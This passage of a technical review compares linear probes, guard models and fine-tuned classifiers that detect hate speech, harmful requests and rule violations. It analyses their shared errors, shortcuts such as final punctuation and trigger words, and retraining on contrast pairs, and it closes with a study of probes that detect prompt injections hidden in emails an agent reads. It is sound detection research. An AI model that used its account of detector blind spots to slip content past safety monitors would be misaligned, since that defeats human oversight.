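It isn't obvious what this drop means, because the paper contradicts itself. It first describes lower accuracy on the cleaned prompts as what we should expect from a probe that understands harm. It then treats the drop as evidence that the probes don't understand harm, while a table caption claims that their accuracy stayed high. The interpretation depends on which label counts as correct for a cleaned prompt:

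- If the correct label is "harmful", the probes mostly stopped flagging the prompts once the harmful words were gone. A probe that understands harm would do the same, and so would one that only looks for harmful words.
- If the correct label is "harmless", the probes flagged 63% to 92% of prompts about things like baking bread. They must then have been reacting to something that the cleaning left in place.

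A follow-up experiment supports the second interpretation. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned prompts, and the probes' accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. They describe this as the probes correctly recognising harmless text, so "harmless" must be the correct label.

On that interpretation, the experiment supports the paper's conclusion that the probes react to form more than to harm. But it doesn't show that they rely on trigger words, since the probes still flagged most of the prompts after cleaning had removed those words. The experiment also lacks a control that paraphrases the original harmful prompts. If the probes classified the paraphrases as harmless too, the paraphrasing itself would be hiding whatever they respond to. If the probes still flagged the paraphrases, they would be detecting some of the harm.

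Three of the models that Wang and colleagues probed classified between 96.5% and 100% of harmful and harmless prompts correctly when instructed to judge whether the prompts were safe. As with quoted hate, a probe on the text alone may miss a distinction that the model makes when asked directly.

In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) got much better results on the same kind of task, using 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The directions were fitted from only 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They separated harmful prompts from safe XSTest prompts with an average AUROC of at least 0.975 for each of three collections of harmful prompts, two of which were not used in the fitting.

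This does not necessarily contradict the 40% to 80% false alarms that Wang and colleagues found, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Suppose that ordinary harmless prompts score −5, XSTest prompts +1 and harmful prompts +6. A threshold halfway between the ordinary and the harmful prompts would be +0.5, so the probe would flag every XSTest prompt despite an AUROC of 1. A threshold of +3 would remove these false alarms.

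The thresholds in Llorente-Saguer's study could have been set this way. A third of the harmless prompts came from XSTest, yet with thresholds that flagged only 1% of the harmless prompts, the probes still caught about 80% of the harmful ones on average. Alarming words alone therefore can't explain how the probes rank prompts.

The study also found a shortcut in punctuation. Every prompt in AdvBench, a common collection of harmful instructions, ends with a full stop, while prompts in Alpaca, a common collection of harmless ones, almost never do. Checking only for final punctuation separated the two with an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer removed final punctuation before training. The full stop may have contributed to Wang and colleagues' results on cleaned AdvBench prompts, if the cleaning left it in place. It can't fully explain those results, because HarmBench prompts have no final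 punctuation and gave similar ones.

### Why there is no single toxicity direction

Linear probes for the same concept can have different directions, though researchers often write about "the" direction for a concept. Llorente-Saguer compared two ways of pooling activations from the same layer to get a direction for harmful instructions. One used only the last token of the prompt, and the other took the maximum of each activation dimension across the tokens. The two directions were 73° apart on average across four instruction-tuned models.

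Identical directions would be 0° apart. In a space with about 1,000 dimensions, two random directions are usually within about four degrees of 90°. The two harm directions are therefore more similar than two random directions would be, but only weakly related.

The two directions also differed in fitting method. The last-token direction was a difference of means, while Llorente-Saguer optimised the other to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. That difference probably explains only a small part of the angle between them, since the two methods gave directions 9° apart on average when the pooling was the same.

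The last-token and max-pooled directions both separated harmful from harmless prompts, with AUROCs of at least 0.98 using their own pooling method and at least 0.90 using the other's. Removing the last-token direction from the activations changed the AUROC of a refitted max-pooled probe by at most 0.02. Similar accuracy on a benchmark therefore doesn't show that two probes have learned the same thing.

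The angle between two probes' directions could matter a great deal for contrast pairs. Suppose two probes read the same activations, their directions are 73° apart, and the difference between the activations for a direct insult and a quoted one lies in the plane containing both directions. If that difference is at right angles to the first probe's direction, the first probe gives both sentences the same score and cannot separate them. The second probe's direction captures 96% of the difference's length, because sin 73° ≈ 0.96, so the second probe could separate them even if both probes had the same accuracy on ordinary text. Probes with different pooling rules also read different vectors, which could increase or reduce this gap in performance.

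The harm direction can also change when developers fine-tune a model. In three of the four model families, it moved by 17° to 39° between the base and instruction-tuned versions, and in Gemma-3 it moved by 73°. When Llorente-Saguer applied the base model's direction to the instruction-tuned Gemma-3, it caught 18% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 75% for the tuned model's own direction. We don't know whether directions for hate speech vary this much, but a HateCheck result for one version of a model may not apply to the next.

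### Models pre-trained on toxic text

Li and colleagues provide evidence that models can represent toxicity independently of offensive words. They compared their two versions of Olmo-1B on ToxiGen, a dataset designed mainly to capture hateful statements without slurs or swearing. A probe that responds only to such words should do poorly on it.

Li and colleagues trained a separate probe on the last-token output of each attention head, one of the parallel units that carry out a layer's attention step, using 8,960 human-labeled statements. The probes for the model pre-trained with 4chan posts were more accurate on average, but the difference was small (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18, presumably in percentage points). This model also had more heads with unusually high accuracy, which Li and colleagues considered more important.

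Li and colleagues explain the result with an experiment on a tiny transformer that had to represent more features than it had dimensions, so some features had to share directions. When a feature was rare in the training data, its direction overlapped more with another feature's, and the overlap shrank as they added more examples. If the same happens with toxicity, a probe on a model that saw little toxic text may also react to unrelated features. But they measured overlap only in the tiny model, and the probe accuracy they measured for Olmo-1B can rise for other reasons.

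Li and colleagues kept the filtered text constant and added the 4chan posts, so the second model was trained on about 28% more text. Some of its advantage could come from the amount of added text rather than its toxicity. Adding the same amount of ordinary forum text to the first model would make the comparison fairer.

ToxiGen also has lexical cues. Its hateful statements, even those without slurs, may mention crime or disease more often than its harmless statements about the same group, and a linear probe could learn those associations. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained on word counts would show how much of the probe's accuracy they explain.

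A probe trained on ToxiGen shows whether a model's activations contain information about hate expressed without slurs. A probe trained on Jigsaw comments may not use that information even if it is there, because offensive words are enough to separate many of the toxic comments in its training data from the non-toxic ones.

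## Whether probes and classifier heads fail the same cases

Linear probes and fine-tuned classifiers both seem to react to offensive words, but they could still misclassify different sentences. No published study appears to compare them on hate speech sentence by sentence. The closest evidence comes from detectors for harmful requests, violations of written rules, and abusive language in general.

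### Two meanings of "the same cases"

Two detectors can fail the same cases in a weak sense, by having similar accuracy on each functional test, or in a stronger sense, by misclassifying the same individual sentences more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

Suppose a probe misclassifies 55 of HateCheck's 81 reclaimed-slur sentences and a classifier head misclassifies 50. Their accuracies are 32% and 38%, so they fail the same cases in the weak sense. If their errors were independent, the number of sentences that both get wrong would be about

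55 × 50 / 81 ≈ 34

The actual number could be anything from 24 to 50. Suppose it is 48:

| | Head wrong | Head right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe wrong | 48 | 7 | 55 |
| Probe right | 2 | 24 | 26 |
| Total | 50 | 31 | 81 |

The two detectors agree on 72 of the 81 sentences, or 88.9%. With independent errors, they would agree on 54.2%. Cohen's kappa expresses the difference as a share of the largest possible improvement over chance:

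κ = (0.889 − 0.542) / (1 − 0.542) ≈ 0.76

Kappa cannot exceed 0.87 here because the detectors make different numbers of errors. A value of 0.76 therefore indicates a very large overlap.

Researchers should calculate kappa separately for each functional test. Suppose two detectors each misclassify 80% of one test and 10% of another test of the same size, and their errors are independent within each test. If we pool the tests, kappa is about 0.49, but only because one test is harder for both detectors. Pooling different slurs within a test can have the same effect. If both detectors flag every use of f\*ggot and accept every use of b\*tch, their errors will overlap on the reclaimed slurs. This overlap is a real similarity, but a separate kappa for each slur would show whether their errors have anything else in common.

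Kappa is also uninformative when a detector gets nearly everything wrong. In 2021, Perspective misclassified 128 of the 133 negated-hate sentences. A probe that misclassified 120 of the 133 would have to share at least 115 errors with Perspective, which is about the number expected by chance. In such cases it is better to correlate the two detectors' scores, which can still show whether they rank the sentences similarly.

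If two detectors can't distinguish the hateful sentence in a contrast pair from the non-hateful one, they make the same error whenever they both flag both sentences or both accept them. Their error overlap on these pairs then depends only on whether they respond the same way to the words the sentences share.

### The missing experiment

There still seem to be no published HateCheck scores for a linear probe. We can't simply compare a new probe with existing scores for other detectors, because those scores vary too much. *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) reports how several moderation systems did on the suite when only their hate-specific categories counted:

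| System | Hateful sentences missed (of 2,563) | Harmless sentences flagged (of 1,165) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0 | 23 |
| Llama Guard | 494 | 31 |
| Perspective | 482 | 249 |

A probe with several hundred errors could share at most 23 of them with OpenAI's service but hundreds with Perspective. Isolating the difference between a probe and a classifier head requires building both from the same language model and training texts.

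The experiment would also need a lexical baseline trained on those texts. The training labels should mark hate speech rather than toxicity, since HateCheck counts some toxic sentences as harmless. The researcher should set all three thresholds by the same rule, for example so that each detector flags 5% of the harmless held-out texts. Otherwise one detector may have more false alarms just because its threshold is lower.

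Each detector would then classify all of HateCheck's sentences. For each test, the researcher would report each detector's accuracy and the kappa between every two detectors. For the contrast pairs, the researcher should also report balanced pair accuracy and the share of pairs in which the hateful sentence gets the higher score.

To interpret the kappa between the probe and the head, we need to compare it with the kappa between two heads trained with different random seeds, because fine-tuning depends on random choices such as the order of the training texts. Suppose the kappa between the probe and a head is 0.76 on reclaimed slurs. If the kappa between the two heads is 0.78, the probe agrees with a head about as much as another head would. If it is 0.95, the probe agrees with a head less than another head would.

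The lexical baseline helps explain any errors that the probe and the classifier head share. If all three detectors misclassify the same sentences, the words in the training texts are probably enough to explain the errors. If the probe and the head share errors that the baseline doesn't make, the language model is a more likely source.

### Matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests

The closest existing experiment, in *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026), tested probes on 450 pairs of requests to chatbots. The two requests in each pair share a topic and have a similar form, but only one is harmful. For example, one might ask for help deploying malware and the other for help analysing it during an authorised investigation. Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed every pair by hand.

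Schwarz fitted difference-of-means probes on five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each probe took as input the maximum of each activation dimension across tokens and was fitted on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. Schwarz used another 200 requests to choose the layer and to set the threshold at the score that 95% of the harmful ones exceeded.

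Schwarz then applied the unchanged probes to a broad test set of AdvBench and safe XSTest prompts and to the main set of 70 matched pairs. Two lexical baselines, one using words and word pairs and the other using short character sequences, had the same training data and threshold rule. The last column below follows from the two before it.

| Detector | AUROC, broad test set | AUROC, matched pairs | Pairs ranked correctly (%) | Harmful requests caught (%) | Harmless partners flagged (%) | Balanced pair accuracy (%) |
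|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 82.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 51 |
| Probe, Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 88.6 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 50 |
| Probe, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 92.9 | 94.3 | 81.4 | 56 |
| Probe, Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 92.9 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 51 |
| Probe, Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 92.9 | 94.3 | 68.6 | 63 |
| Lexical baseline, words | 0.976 | 0.535 | 59.3 | 72.9 | 65.7 | 54 |
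| Lexical baseline, characters | 0.987 | 0.567 | 70.0 | 78.6 | 80.0 | 49 |

The probes were almost perfect on the broad test set, but on the matched pairs they flagged most of the harmless requests too. They still scored the harmful request higher in 83% to 93% of the pairs, so they responded to some difference between the two. When Schwarz chose new thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on the others, the probes' balanced accuracy rose to between 67% and 77%. The remaining errors occur because a harmless request on one topic can score higher than a harmful request on another, and no single threshold can classify both correctly.

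With new thresholds, the lexical baselines reached only 50% and 56%, and they ranked far fewer pairs correctly than the probes did, so the probes used information that the baselines did not have. The verdicts alone might suggest that the probes were no better than word counts, and a HateCheck comparison that reported only accuracy could miss a difference like this.

### Different errors from the same activations

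Schwarz also trained logistic regression, a support vector machine with curved boundaries and a small neural network on the same activations and labels. These classifiers made the opposite error. They flagged 0% to 21% of the harmless partners but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests.

Two linear probes on Llama made mostly different errors on the 140 requests. The difference-of-means probe made 69 errors, all of them false alarms. The logistic probe made 38, of which only 5 were false alarms. The two can therefore share at most 5 errors, compared with about 19 expected by chance. The difference-of-means probe ranked 83% of the pairs correctly and the logistic probe 94%, so much of the difference in their errors must come from where their thresholds fall on the new requests.

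The logistic probes had balanced pair accuracies of 70% to 80% at their original thresholds. The lexical baselines also used logistic regression, so this is the study's fairest comparison between activations and word counts, and the activations did clearly better. But these probes missed between a third and 57% of the harmful requests, so they aren't necessarily better filters.

Classifiers that Schwarz trained directly on matched pairs separated the requests in held-out pairs with an AUROC of at least 0.980 for the three models tested. But a word-based baseline trained on matched pairs reached 0.955, and adding the activations' predictions to a text-only classifier didn't improve it. The pairs evidently contain words that distinguish the harmful request, even though those words were little use to a detector trained on AdvBench and Alpaca. The high AUROC therefore doesn't establish that the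 original probes failed to use a distinction already present in the activations.

Schwarz did not test a fine-tuned classifier head, so the study can't show whether one would make the same errors as the probes. Some of the pairs may also be poorly matched. Schwarz used GPT-5.6 Sol as an automatic judge, and it agreed with 94% of the labels but rated only 72% of the pairs as similar in form.

### Why the XSTest results differ

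At their original thresholds, Schwarz's difference-of-means probes flagged at most 3 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts. The probes Wang and colleagues tested in 2025 flagged 40% to 80% of them. Schwarz doesn't explain this gap, but several differences between the two studies could account for it.

One difference is the threshold, as in the earlier comparison with Llorente-Saguer's probes. Schwarz required a score typical of AdvBench's harmful requests, while Wang and colleagues used a support vector machine, which normally puts its boundary between the two training classes.

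The form of the training prompts could also matter. AdvBench and Alpaca consist mainly of commands, while most XSTest prompts are questions. A probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca probably wouldn't learn to treat questions as harmful. Wang and colleagues don't name the training data for their XSTest result, but in other experiments they used ForbiddenQuestions for harmful prompts and Alpaca for harmless ones. A probe trained that way could learn to flag questions, and it would then flag XSTest prompts whether or not they contained alarming words.

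Wang and colleagues also used the last token in the last layer, while Schwarz took maximum values across tokens in an earlier layer. Neither study varied these choices on XSTest, so we don't know how much each contributed. A researcher could start by testing both kinds of probe on ordinary questions without alarming words.

The lexical baselines also flagged only 4.8% and 0.8% of the XSTest prompts. A detector can therefore pass this test even if it cannot distinguish killing a person from killing a computer process. The Llama probe flagged none of the 250 XSTest prompts but flagged 69 of the 70 harmless partners. A toxicity probe might similarly leave "The damn printer has broken again" unflagged and still flag a sentence that quotes hate to denounce it.

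### Probes and guard models on written rules

Guard models are language models fine-tuned to flag unsafe text, so they are closely related to classifier heads. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) compared guard models with probes on whether a scenario violates a written rule. To judge this correctly, a detector has to combine two parts of a text, much as it has to combine a hateful phrase with the words that reject it.

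Sadhu and colleagues' difference-of-means probe on Llama-3.2-1B had an average AUROC of 0.952 across 20 regulatory domains. When they deleted the rule from every case and refitted the probe, the average was 0.955. It was also 0.955 when they replaced each rule with one from a different domain, but it fell to 0.563 when they kept the rule and deleted the scenario. The probe seems to have recognised scenarios that sound like violations without using the rule. A sentiment direction they fitted on film reviews reached 0.914 on the same task, so much of the probe's success may come from negative tone.

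In those cases, the label could usually be predicted from the scenario alone. Sadhu and colleagues therefore built a second test from 200 templates, each with two rules and two scenarios. In an invented example, one rule requires a company to delete customer data within 90 days, and the other requires keeping it for at least 90 days. The company deletes the data after 30 days in one scenario and after 400 in the other. Each scenario violates one rule and complies with the other, so predicting the label requires both the rule and the scenario.

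| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Lexical baseline | 0.500 |
| Difference-of-means probes on three models | 0.50–0.54 |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 |
| Latent Policy Guard | 0.535 |
| 8B language model, one-token answer | 0.507 |
| Same language model, reasoning step by step | 0.849 |

The results for Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard provide little evidence about shared weaknesses, because these models never receive the rule. Latent Policy Guard does receive it. In a separate test, it correctly identified the position of the relevant rule in a list 91% to 95% of the time, but replacing the violated rule with one that permits the conduct changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases. This is better evidence that a fine-tuned detector can share the probes' failure to combine the two parts of a text.

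This is still only weak evidence, because Sadhu and colleagues don't report how often the probes and guard models agreed on individual cases.

The language model's result with step-by-step reasoning shows that the task is solvable, though it comes from only 40 templates. Probes that Sadhu and colleagues trained directly on the crossed cases did much worse, with a best AUROC of 0.670 for a small neural network on Qwen3-8B. Word counts can't help on this test, so it is a stricter test of the activations than Schwarz's matched-pair training. After one pass through the model, the activations may not contain the comparison that the task requires. A hate speech probe could do better, because recognising that "stop calling them disgusting" is an objection is probably easier than comparing 400 days with a 90-day limit.

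### Equal averages with different errors

Sadhu and colleagues also fitted a single probe direction on ten datasets and tested it on an eleventh, repeating this so that each dataset was left out once. The probe and a lexical baseline both had an average AUROC of 0.728. This tie might suggest that the probe relies on words, but the averages hide large differences between datasets:

| Left-out dataset | Probe | Lexical baseline |
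|---|---|---|
| OmniCompliance (regulations) | 0.783 | 0.523 |
| TRIDENT-law (legal ethics) | 0.549 | 0.865 |
| TRIDENT-finance (financial ethics) | 0.737 | 0.836 |
| ToxicChat (messages to chatbots) | 0.706 | 0.674 |
| BeaverTails (unsafe answers) | 0.820 | 0.703 |

The probe did better on five of the eleven datasets and the baseline on six, so they don't fail the same cases. If a probe and a classifier head get the same total score on HateCheck, we should compare them test by test before concluding that they have the same weaknesses.

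### Concept vectors inside classifier heads

Two older studies examined which features fine-tuned abuse classifiers respond to, and one of them used HateCheck. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2023) tested three classifiers that other developers had fine-tuned from RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. The training data were Jigsaw comments, comments from the Civil Comments platform and tweets from the TweetEval collection.

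The researchers compared sentences such as "[IDENTITY] are disgusting" (F2) with denouncements such as "You have to stop calling [IDENTITY] disgusting" (F21). They measured each classifier's accuracy at every threshold from 0 to 1 and subtracted the average from 1. They call the result "false sufficiency" because a classifier with a high value treats negative words about a group as sufficient for abuse.

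This measure has a simple interpretation. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless sentences, accuracy at threshold t is

1/2 + (H(t) − F(t)) / 2

where H(t) and F(t) are the shares of hateful and harmless sentences that score above t. Averaged over all thresholds, H(t) equals the mean score of the hateful sentences, m_H, and F(t) equals the mean score of the harmless ones, m_N. It follows that

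false sufficiency = 1/2 − (m_H − m_N) / 2

The published values were 0.40 for the Jigsaw classifier, 0.41 for Civil Comments and 0.50 for TweetEval. On average, the hateful sentences therefore scored only about 0.20 higher than the denouncements with Jigsaw and 0.18 higher with Civil Comments. With TweetEval, the average scores were practically equal. All three classifiers flagged most of the denouncements over a wide range of thresholds.

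As with Schwarz's probes, a classifier could still rank most pairs correctly despite a high false sufficiency.

Nejadgholi and colleagues used concept vectors to test whether the classifiers relied on negative words. They trained a linear classifier on the abuse classifier's internal representations to separate sentences such as "[IDENTITY] are [negative word]" from random tweets. The concept vector is the linear classifier's weight vector, so it is a kind of linear probe inside a fine-tuned model. The researchers then calculated how much the abuse score would rise if they moved an unrelated tweet's representation slightly along this vector.

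The concept vector had an average effect of 0.15 on the TweetEval classifier, compared with 0.01 for vectors fitted to random tweets. On the Jigsaw classifier, its average effect was 0.04, no larger than for random vectors, although the effect was positive for every tweet. The larger effect on TweetEval fits that classifier's worse result on the denouncements. But the Jigsaw classifier also failed to separate the two tests well, so a small effect of the concept vector does not guarantee that a classifier handles counter-speech.

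A second set of sentences, about groups such as teachers and football players, suggests that negative words alone don't explain the problem. It contrasts abuse with harmless sentences, such as one saying it is reasonable for a group to feel vindictive. For words related to disgust, the Jigsaw classifier's false sufficiency was 0.08, which means abusive sentences scored about 0.84 higher on average than harmless ones. That set uses different negative words in the abusive and harmless sentences, while F2 and F21 can use the same word in both. The classifier may therefore have learned which negative words are usually abusive without learning to recognise a denouncement.

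The earlier study, *Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022), tested a classifier with separate outputs for several kinds of toxicity. Profanity raised the general toxicity score for an average of 88% of random tweets but the identity attack score for only 1%. For very negative words, the figures were 87% and 0%. The test sentences had the form "They are [word]" and did not name a group, so we would expect low sensitivity for identity attacks. Still, the outputs all use the same underlying RoBERTa model, so detectors can differ greatly in what they respond to even when they share a representation.

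### Probing and fine-tuning on hate speech datasets

*Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) compares the two kinds of training more directly. It covers four datasets and several embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. On ToxiGen, a linear probe on NV-Embed's vectors scored about two points lower in macro F1 than a fine-tuned NV-Embed. Fine-tuning evidently added little there, perhaps because the vectors already contained most of the useful information.

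The other published comparisons also change the model. The NV-Embed probe beat a fine-tuned E5 model by about three points on ToxiGen and did about as well on the Implicit Hate Corpus. Fine-tuned E5 did better on DynaHate and on SBIC, a collection of social media posts. DynaHate is the most relevant dataset because people wrote many of its texts to fool a classifier. E5's advantage there could mean that fine-tuning helps with difficult contrasts, but it could also reflect differences between the two models.

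These F1 scores don't show whether the probes and the fine-tuned models misclassify the same texts.

Detectors that use internal representations can also differ from one another as much as they differ from guard models. SIREN, a detector of this kind trained for safety, had an AUROC of 0.697 on Sadhu and colleagues' 20 regulatory domains, slightly below Llama Guard 3's 0.749. Sadhu and colleagues' own probe reached 0.952, but only it had training examples from those domains. The gap is therefore mostly due to training data, and is weak evidence about the effect of reading activations rather than using a fine-tuned model.

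### Labels, representation and readout

A probe and a head can make the same error because their training labels are poor, the language model doesn't represent the relevant distinction, or the final formula doesn't use it, and each of these problems needs a different fix.

Labels can have a large effect on which harmless sentences are flagged. In *Classification is a RAG problem*, OpenAI's moderation service wrongly flagged 23 harmless HateCheck sentences when only the service's hate category counted, and 413 when any category counted. Many of the extra 390 probably contain something that the other categories cover, such as insults to individuals, so a probe and a head that both learn from toxicity labels may both flag them.

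The representation is the cause when the activations don't contain the distinction in any usable form, so that every readout fails however good the labels are. The weak results of probes trained on crossed rules and scenarios point to this cause. A model's correct answers to direct questions don't rule it out. Qwen 2.5 32B picked the harmful request in both orders for 144 of 151 pairs from Schwarz, but its probe used activations from the requests without any such question.

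The readout is the formula that turns activations into a classification, including the pooling rule and the threshold. Schwarz's difference-of-means and logistic probes used the same labels and activations, so their opposite errors must come from the readout. Schwarz also tested a difference-of-means probe that corrects for variation within each class, which flagged only 16% to 26% of the harmless partners and caught 94% to 97% of the harmful requests. This fits the earlier argument that such a correction can reduce a probe's reliance on slurs, but Schwarz also changed the training data, the pooling and the prompt format, so we can't attribute the result to the correction alone. By contrast, Wang and colleagues got similarly poor results on their cleaned prompts from a support vector machine, logistic regression and a neural network.

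The missing HateCheck experiment could separate these causes by changing one of them at a time:

| Detectors to compare | What differs |
|---|---|
| Logistic probes trained on toxicity labels and on hate labels | Labels |
| Difference-of-means and logistic probes on the same activations | Readout |
| Logistic probes on the original model and on its fine-tuned version | Representation |

The last comparison replaces the fine-tuned model's classifier head with a new logistic probe, so that both detectors have the same kind of readout. If the new probe doesn't flag the quoted hate that the original model's probe flagged, fine-tuning has improved the representation. If it makes the same errors, fine-tuning hasn't helped with these sentences.

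The second outcome seems more likely for reclaimed slurs and quoted hate when the training data is ordinary. If harmless texts with slurs are as rare as in the first section's invented dataset, a classifier head gains little accuracy by handling them correctly. It could also get them right by memorising a few texts instead of learning what a quotation is.

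## Whether retraining on the failed cases repairs a probe

If a toxicity probe flags quoted hate, a new probe trained on contrast pairs can help only if the activations already encode the difference between quoting hate and endorsing it. Retraining is therefore both a possible repair and a test of whether they encode that difference. But the new probe has to be tested on kinds of sentences that weren't in its training data. Otherwise it could pass just by learning the wording of the pairs.

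Since there are apparently no published HateCheck results for linear probes, the evidence comes from fine-tuned classifiers and from probes for other tasks.

### Absent and unused information

Classifiers often leave useful information unused. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that networks trained on data with a misleading cue, such as an image's background, often learned the relevant features too, even when the cue was much simpler than those features. Retraining only the last linear layer matched or outperformed the best existing methods. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that such retraining works mainly by lowering the weights on the misleading features, which stay in the representation.

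A toxicity probe is also a single linear layer, so retraining it might work too. But according to the mathematical analysis in *Freeze then Train* (2022), a network learns the relevant features well only if they are much less noisy than the misleading ones. If the relevant features make up only a small part of the representation, a new last layer has trouble amplifying them.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain why a logistic probe may ignore a distinction that it could read. Training usually includes a penalty on the squared length of w. If the activations have variance λ along some direction, and that direction contributes variance v² to the scores, its share of the penalty is proportional to

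v² / λ

A direction with one twenty-fifth of the variance therefore incurs 25 times the regularization penalty for the same effect on the score. If slurs change the activations much more than quotation does, the probe will tend to rely on slurs.

Whitening removes this preference by rescaling the activations so that every direction has the same variance. It needs no new labels, but it does need exceptions in the training data. In Holstege and colleagues' simplified model, a real feature and a misleading cue are equally noisy (variance σ²), and the cue has correlation ρ with the label. With more noise dimensions than training examples, their theorem implies that a whitened probe weights the real feature more heavily than the cue by a factor of

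(1 + σ² − ρ²) / (ρσ²)

This factor compares the two features after adjusting for their scale. With σ² = 0.01, it is about 46 if the cue agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples, but only 5 if it agrees in 99%. It approaches 1 as the share of examples where the cue and label disagree falls to zero. Contrast pairs add such examples.

### Fine-tuning on HateCheck itself

In *Checking HATECHECK*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) fine-tuned BERT on the Davidson or Founta tweets and then on part of HateCheck. To see how well the HateCheck training generalized, they held out one functional test, identity group or test class at a time. A test class is a set of related tests, such as the two negation tests.

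| Held out | Number of splits | Change in accuracy on held-out sentences |
|---|---|---|
| One functional test | 29 | Increase (p < 0.001) |
| One identity group | 7 | Larger increase (p < 0.001) |
| One test class | 11 | No significant change (p = 0.72 for Davidson, 0.17 for Founta) |

The abstract says that accuracy on held-out classes decreased, but the p-values support only the claim that it did not improve. The classifiers became significantly worse at classifying the original tweets.

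The gain on held-out groups is unsurprising, because the training data included the same templates with other group names. The gain on held-out tests may come from training on other tests in the same class. In eight of the eleven classes, which contain 22 of the 29 tests, all tests have the same label. With F20 held out, for example, the classifier still trains on F21, where every sentence is a harmless objection to hate. It can improve on F20 by learning that sentences in this style are harmless. The average gain disappeared when whole classes were held out, which removes these related tests from the training data.

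Luz de Araujo and Roth also used some of the held-out sentences to choose the training settings. This should have favoured the held-out results, so the lack of a gain on whole classes is more convincing.

Some errors on real tweets suggest what the classifiers had learned from HateCheck. One tweet requesting a scholarship has a space after almost every letter. After training on HateCheck, the probability a classifier gave to the correct label, non-hateful, fell from 98% to 1%. HateCheck's sentences with added spaces are all hateful, so the classifier had probably learned to treat the spacing as a sign of hate. A hateful tweet about "hipster f\*ggots" was misclassified as non-hateful after the training, with the probability of the correct label falling from 98% to 0.2%. These changes are among the largest, so we can't infer from them how common such errors were.

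### Retraining only the last layer

A follow-up by Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, is more relevant to probes because it includes classifiers whose lower layers stayed fixed. They used test suites for sentiment, paraphrases and reading comprehension. They first fine-tuned BERT on ordinary task data, then trained it on a mixture of task and suite data. They updated either the whole model or only the last layer.

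Their published scores combine the average pass rate on the suite with accuracy on the original task. For sentiment, the pass rates work out as follows, in per cent:

| Test sentences | Before suite training | Last layer retrained | Whole model retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sentences from trained tests | 61 | 69 | 97 |
| Held-out tests | 61 | 62 | 89 |
| Held-out classes | 61 | 60 | 72 |

Retraining the last layer achieved little, even on the kinds of test that the classifier had trained on. BERT's final vectors probably didn't contain the necessary distinctions in a form a linear layer could use. A hate speech probe might still do better, because the researchers had already fine-tuned BERT on film reviews, which may have removed useful information, and a probe on a larger model can read any layer.

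When the researchers updated the whole model on suite data alone, accuracy on film reviews fell from 91.7% to 82.3%, but it fell only to 90.8% when they mixed in ordinary data. Retraining a probe can't damage the frozen language model, but the new probe may be worse on ordinary text, so its training data should include the original corpus as well as the contrast pairs.

### Fine-tuning in Southeast Asian languages

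Another possible repair is to train on more real hate speech, without any functional tests. In *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) built a suite for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. It has 22 functional tests per language and 13,579 sentences validated by native speakers. They tested twelve language models on it and on a companion suite for Malay, Mandarin, Singlish and Tamil, then fine-tuned the nine open models on posts from existing hate speech datasets.

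Before fine-tuning, the models did worst on counter-speech. Their scores on it rose after fine-tuning, most clearly in Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese, Malay and Singlish, but models from several families still got fewer than half of these sentences right. Negated hate also remained difficult, with only small improvements in Thai and Vietnamese.

Some of the improvement on counter-speech may have come from the models flagging less text. Ng and colleagues report fewer false alarms overall, but in Indonesian, accuracy fell on implicit hate, on hate expressed through a pronoun in a later clause, and on hate that negates something positive. A higher threshold would have all these effects. Only 29% of the Indonesian training posts were hateful, which could have made the models more reluctant to flag. Balanced pair accuracy would help show whether the models recognised counter-speech better after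 retraining.

The results look better on 19,802 additional sentences that a language model generated. Fine-tuned models had F1 scores of 0.7 to 0.9 on counter-speech, while the original models often scored below 0.5. But when native speakers checked 100 generated sentences per language, the average score for matching the intended test was only 0.47 to 0.70, where 1 would mean that every sentence matched. Many of the sentences meant as counter-speech may therefore not be counter-speech.

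### Retraining a probe on matched texts

The most encouraging evidence for linear probes comes from a different task. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) trained probes to detect instructions that an attacker has hidden in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. They added two kinds of harmless contrast examples to the training data: the same conversation without the hidden instruction, and a harmless notice formatted like the attack.

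The table gives the median percentage of texts flagged across six open models. The classifier is the same before and after retraining, so only the training data differ.

| Text | Familiar applications, before | Familiar applications, after | New applications, before | New applications, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation without the attack | 59 | 17 | 39 | 6 |
| Harmless notice in the attack's formatting | 95 | 11 | 81 | 10 |
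| Harmless instruction to a human reader | 81 | 33 | 58 | 15 |
| Attack without its usual formatting | 97 | 96 | 89 | 58 |

The harmless instructions are the strictest test, because no probe had been trained on them. In familiar applications, false alarms on them fell sharply while the probes still caught nearly all the attacks, so the activations must have contained useful information that the original probes underweighted. In new applications, the retrained probes missed many more attacks, so part of the drop in false alarms there came from lower scores overall.

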